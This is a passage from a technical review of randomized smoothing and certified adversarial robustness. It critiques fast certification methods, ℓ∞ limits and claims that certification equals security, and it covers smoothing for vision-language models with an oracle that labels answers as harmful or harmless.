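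The first row of the table shows how far apart they are. A radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires 84.1% of the votes. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing puts the correct label's share at or above that level on 58.2% of the images, while counting the votes does so on only 0.2%. If both rows use the same network and images, as the experimental setup implies, the claimed lower bound is false for more than half of the test images.

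The paper justifies the method with a theorem that limits the divergence between the Gaussian-based distribution and its Dirichlet substitute. The limit shrinks as the scores vary less under noise, and the paper argues that such stable cases dominate certification. It also objects that ordinary smoothing needs noise training and so is hardly an add-on for existing classifiers, which is a fair complaint. However, the theorem compares two approximations, neither of which is the distribution of the votes. The limit also contains an unknown constant, which the method never subtracts from its bound. The noise is also large. At σ = 0.5, its norm on a 224×224 image is about 194, half the norm of a completely white image.

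Training with noise slightly lowered the certified accuracy of Laplace-Bridged Smoothing on CIFAR-10, even though it makes a network's votes more consistent and so should enlarge any certificate based on them. The paper attributes the drop to noise training bringing the classes' scores closer together and making the approximation less accurate.

The figures are also hard to treat as a guarantee for the unsmoothed network. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing chooses its label from one pass over the clean image, and *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* notes that undefended classifiers often fall to nearly 0% accuracy against perturbations of size 0.5. Attacking the images that Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certifies would be a simple test, but its paper reports no such attacks.

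Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, prove that a similar substitution can fail. They study systems that discard the noisy copies the network is unsure about. In their one-dimensional example, σ is 1 and the input is −0.1. The system labels noisy values below −1 "zero" and those above 1 "one", and discards the rest. "Zero" gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, for which the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the majority switches to "one" as soon as the input passes 0, which is 0.1 away. If the discarded copies are counted in the total, "zero" gets 18.4% and "one" 13.6%, and the two-label formula returns exactly 0.1.

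This counterexample does not directly refute Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which does not filter votes. But it does show that resembling a vote share is not enough to make a probability valid in the radius formula.

### Learning to predict the radius

*RRISE*, from June 2026, trains a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image. Unlike Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, it checks its predictions against real votes. On a set of held-out calibration images, it compares the predicted share of the top label, q, with a Clopper–Pearson lower bound from actual sampling. It then chooses an offset δ large enough to cover the overestimate on most of those images. For a new image, the radius is

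R = σ Φ⁻¹(q − δ)

If q − δ is above one half, then with the chosen probability the predicted label is the smoothed classifier's label and the radius is valid.

This guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary smoothing, which limits the chance of error for each image separately. The offset limits only the share of errors over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set, so the errors may concentrate on one type of image. *RRISE* lists changes in the input distribution as a limitation, and an attacker's deliberately perturbed images are an extreme case. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, while the fast system returns the second network's label. On a perturbed image, that network could give a different answer even inside the certified radius.

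The offset becomes very large when the permitted failure rate is low. For the ViT-Tiny on Tiny ImageNet at σ = 0.1, the published offsets imply these limits:

| Permitted failure rate | Offset δ | Highest possible q − δ | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.34 | none |

Ordinary smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies can reach a certified radius of 0.32 at this noise level with a failure rate of 0.1%. The main comparison in *RRISE* uses a 25% failure rate, where the estimator certifies 27.4% of images and sampling certifies 28.0%. The paper's appendix lists the same 27.43% for the estimator at all four failure rates, including 1%, where no image can have a positive radius. The calculation therefore seems to have left out the offset, and the main comparison probably has the same error.

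The method also requires sampling votes for every training image before it can save any computation. For Tiny ImageNet, this took a billion forward passes, and the method uses less computation than full sampling only after certifying about 100,000 images. The same preparation for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 4,400 GPU-hours with a ViT-B/16.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explicitly makes a similar trade-off. It uses a proxy certificate that takes little compute and whose guarantee holds on average over inputs, with full smoothing as the fallback. The proxy may suit a service that monitors its overall robustness, but a decision about one particular image still needs the votes from full smoothing.

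### A wrong label can have a certificate

A valid certificate does not guarantee that the label is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns every image the same label and so certifies every image. Checking for these errors requires correct labels, which a test set has but a deployed system lacks. Working classifiers can also certify wrong labels, as shown by Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 test, in which the majority label was wrong for some images.

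An image may also be perturbed before it reaches the classifier. The certificate then covers a ball around the perturbed image and does not show whether an attack occurred. But if the attacker is known to have moved the image by less than the certified radius, the original image lies inside the ball and the classifier gives it the same label, so the attack did not cause any error in that label.

Each certificate also has a small chance of being false, usually at most 0.1%, so an attacker who can request a thousand certificates for one image may obtain a false one.

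### Changes spread over every pixel

The certified region is a Euclidean ball, and many attacks instead limit the largest change to any single value. If no value changes by more than t, the Euclidean norm of the perturbation is at most

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √(t² + t² + … + t²) = t√d

where d is the number of values. A Euclidean radius r therefore covers all such changes up to

t = r/√d

A certified ℓ2 radius of R covers arbitrary changes of at most R/√d per value, because changing all d values in an image by t gives a norm of t√d. For a 224×224 RGB image, √d is about 388, so a radius of 3.0, near the top of published results, covers changes of only about 2/255 per value. Covering 4/255 would take a radius of about 6.1, and 8/255 would take about 12.2.

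More noise does not solve this. With 100,000 samples the largest radius is 3.81σ, so σ must be at least t√d/3.81. This requires a σ of 1.6 for t = 4/255 and 3.2 for t = 8/255, the latter more than three times the full range of a pixel value. The required σ grows with √d, though a larger image also has more pixels over which to average out the noise.

Changing the shape of the noise does not remove the problem in general. *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise distribution that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to dt² for nearly all pixels, as it does for Gaussian noise. The result leaves open whether a method that uses more information about the network could do better.

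Cullen and colleagues also state the conversion for other norms. A Euclidean certificate of radius r also covers perturbations whose absolute values sum to less than r, because that sum is never smaller than the Euclidean norm. Small rotations and shifts usually fall outside the certified radius, because they can change many pixel values by large amounts while leaving the picture looking the same.

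### Does certification make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues conclude that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that calling it a guarantee could encourage users to neglect other protections. They argue that the only reliable information certification offers in deployment is that an image without a certificate is risky. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to limit their search to the area outside the certified region, and they recommend showing radii only to trusted users.

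They also criticize the evidence. They argue that a radius of 2 means little to users who don't know how far apart the images in their application are, that results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not carry over to other data, and that papers rarely compare how much computation different kinds of certificate require. They point to differential privacy as a model, because careful work on deployed code in that field exposed rounding errors that could undermine proofs that were sound on paper.

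Cullen and colleagues also consider two objections to their position. The first is that a partial improvement in robustness is still an improvement. They agree, but think that a false sense of security could outweigh the gain. The second is that certification is currently a tool for specialists, who can be expected to know its limits. They answer that specialists pass results on to managers and customers who may take "certified" literally.

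A certificate rules out a successful attack by anyone limited to a perturbation smaller than the certified radius, so it goes too far to claim that only a missing certificate is informative. Knowing the radius does help attackers search faster outside the certified ball, but it cannot produce a successful attack inside it. The harder problem is that nobody can enforce the limit, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect attackers to stay within it. A real attacker may rotate the image, add a sticker or use a larger perturbation.

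### When the output is text

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and returns text. Smoothing requires votes for a limited set of labels, but answers with the same meaning are usually worded differently. If every wording counted as its own class, hardly any answer would win a majority.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* solves this with an oracle, usually another language model, which sorts the answers into classes. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", the commands a robot can execute, or groups of answers with the same meaning. To group answers by meaning, the oracle compares each new answer with the earlier ones and either adds a vote to a matching group or starts a new group. The system adds noise only to the image, so the certificate does not cover a reworded prompt.

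The oracle can make mistakes. Suppose there are two classes, and the oracle confuses them in either direction with probability e. If the true share of the leading class is p, the oracle reports a share of

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,  so  p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

If the reported share is q = 0.90 and the error rate is e = 0.05, the true share is 0.944. The errors pull the reported share toward one half, so ignoring them gives a smaller but still valid radius.

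This depends on the errors being equally likely in both directions. Suppose 45% of the answers are harmless, but the oracle labels a fifth of the harmful ones as harmless and labels all the harmless ones correctly. It then labels 56% of the answers as harmless, and the system can certify the wrong majority. The certificate remains valid for the oracle's labels, but not for whether the answers are actually harmful.

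A certified verdict of "harmless" also does not mean that every answer is harmless. If 95% of the answers to noisy copies are harmless, a system that returned a randomly chosen answer would return a harmful one 5% of the time. In this use, the smoothed system outputs a verdict rather than text.

Computing time matters even more here because generating an answer takes many passes through the model. At one second per answer, 100,000 copies would take 28 hours. The paper proposes using 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies and describes the loss as minimal. By its scaling rule, with α = 0.001, 1,000 copies would lower the average radius by about 17%, and 100 would lower it by about half.
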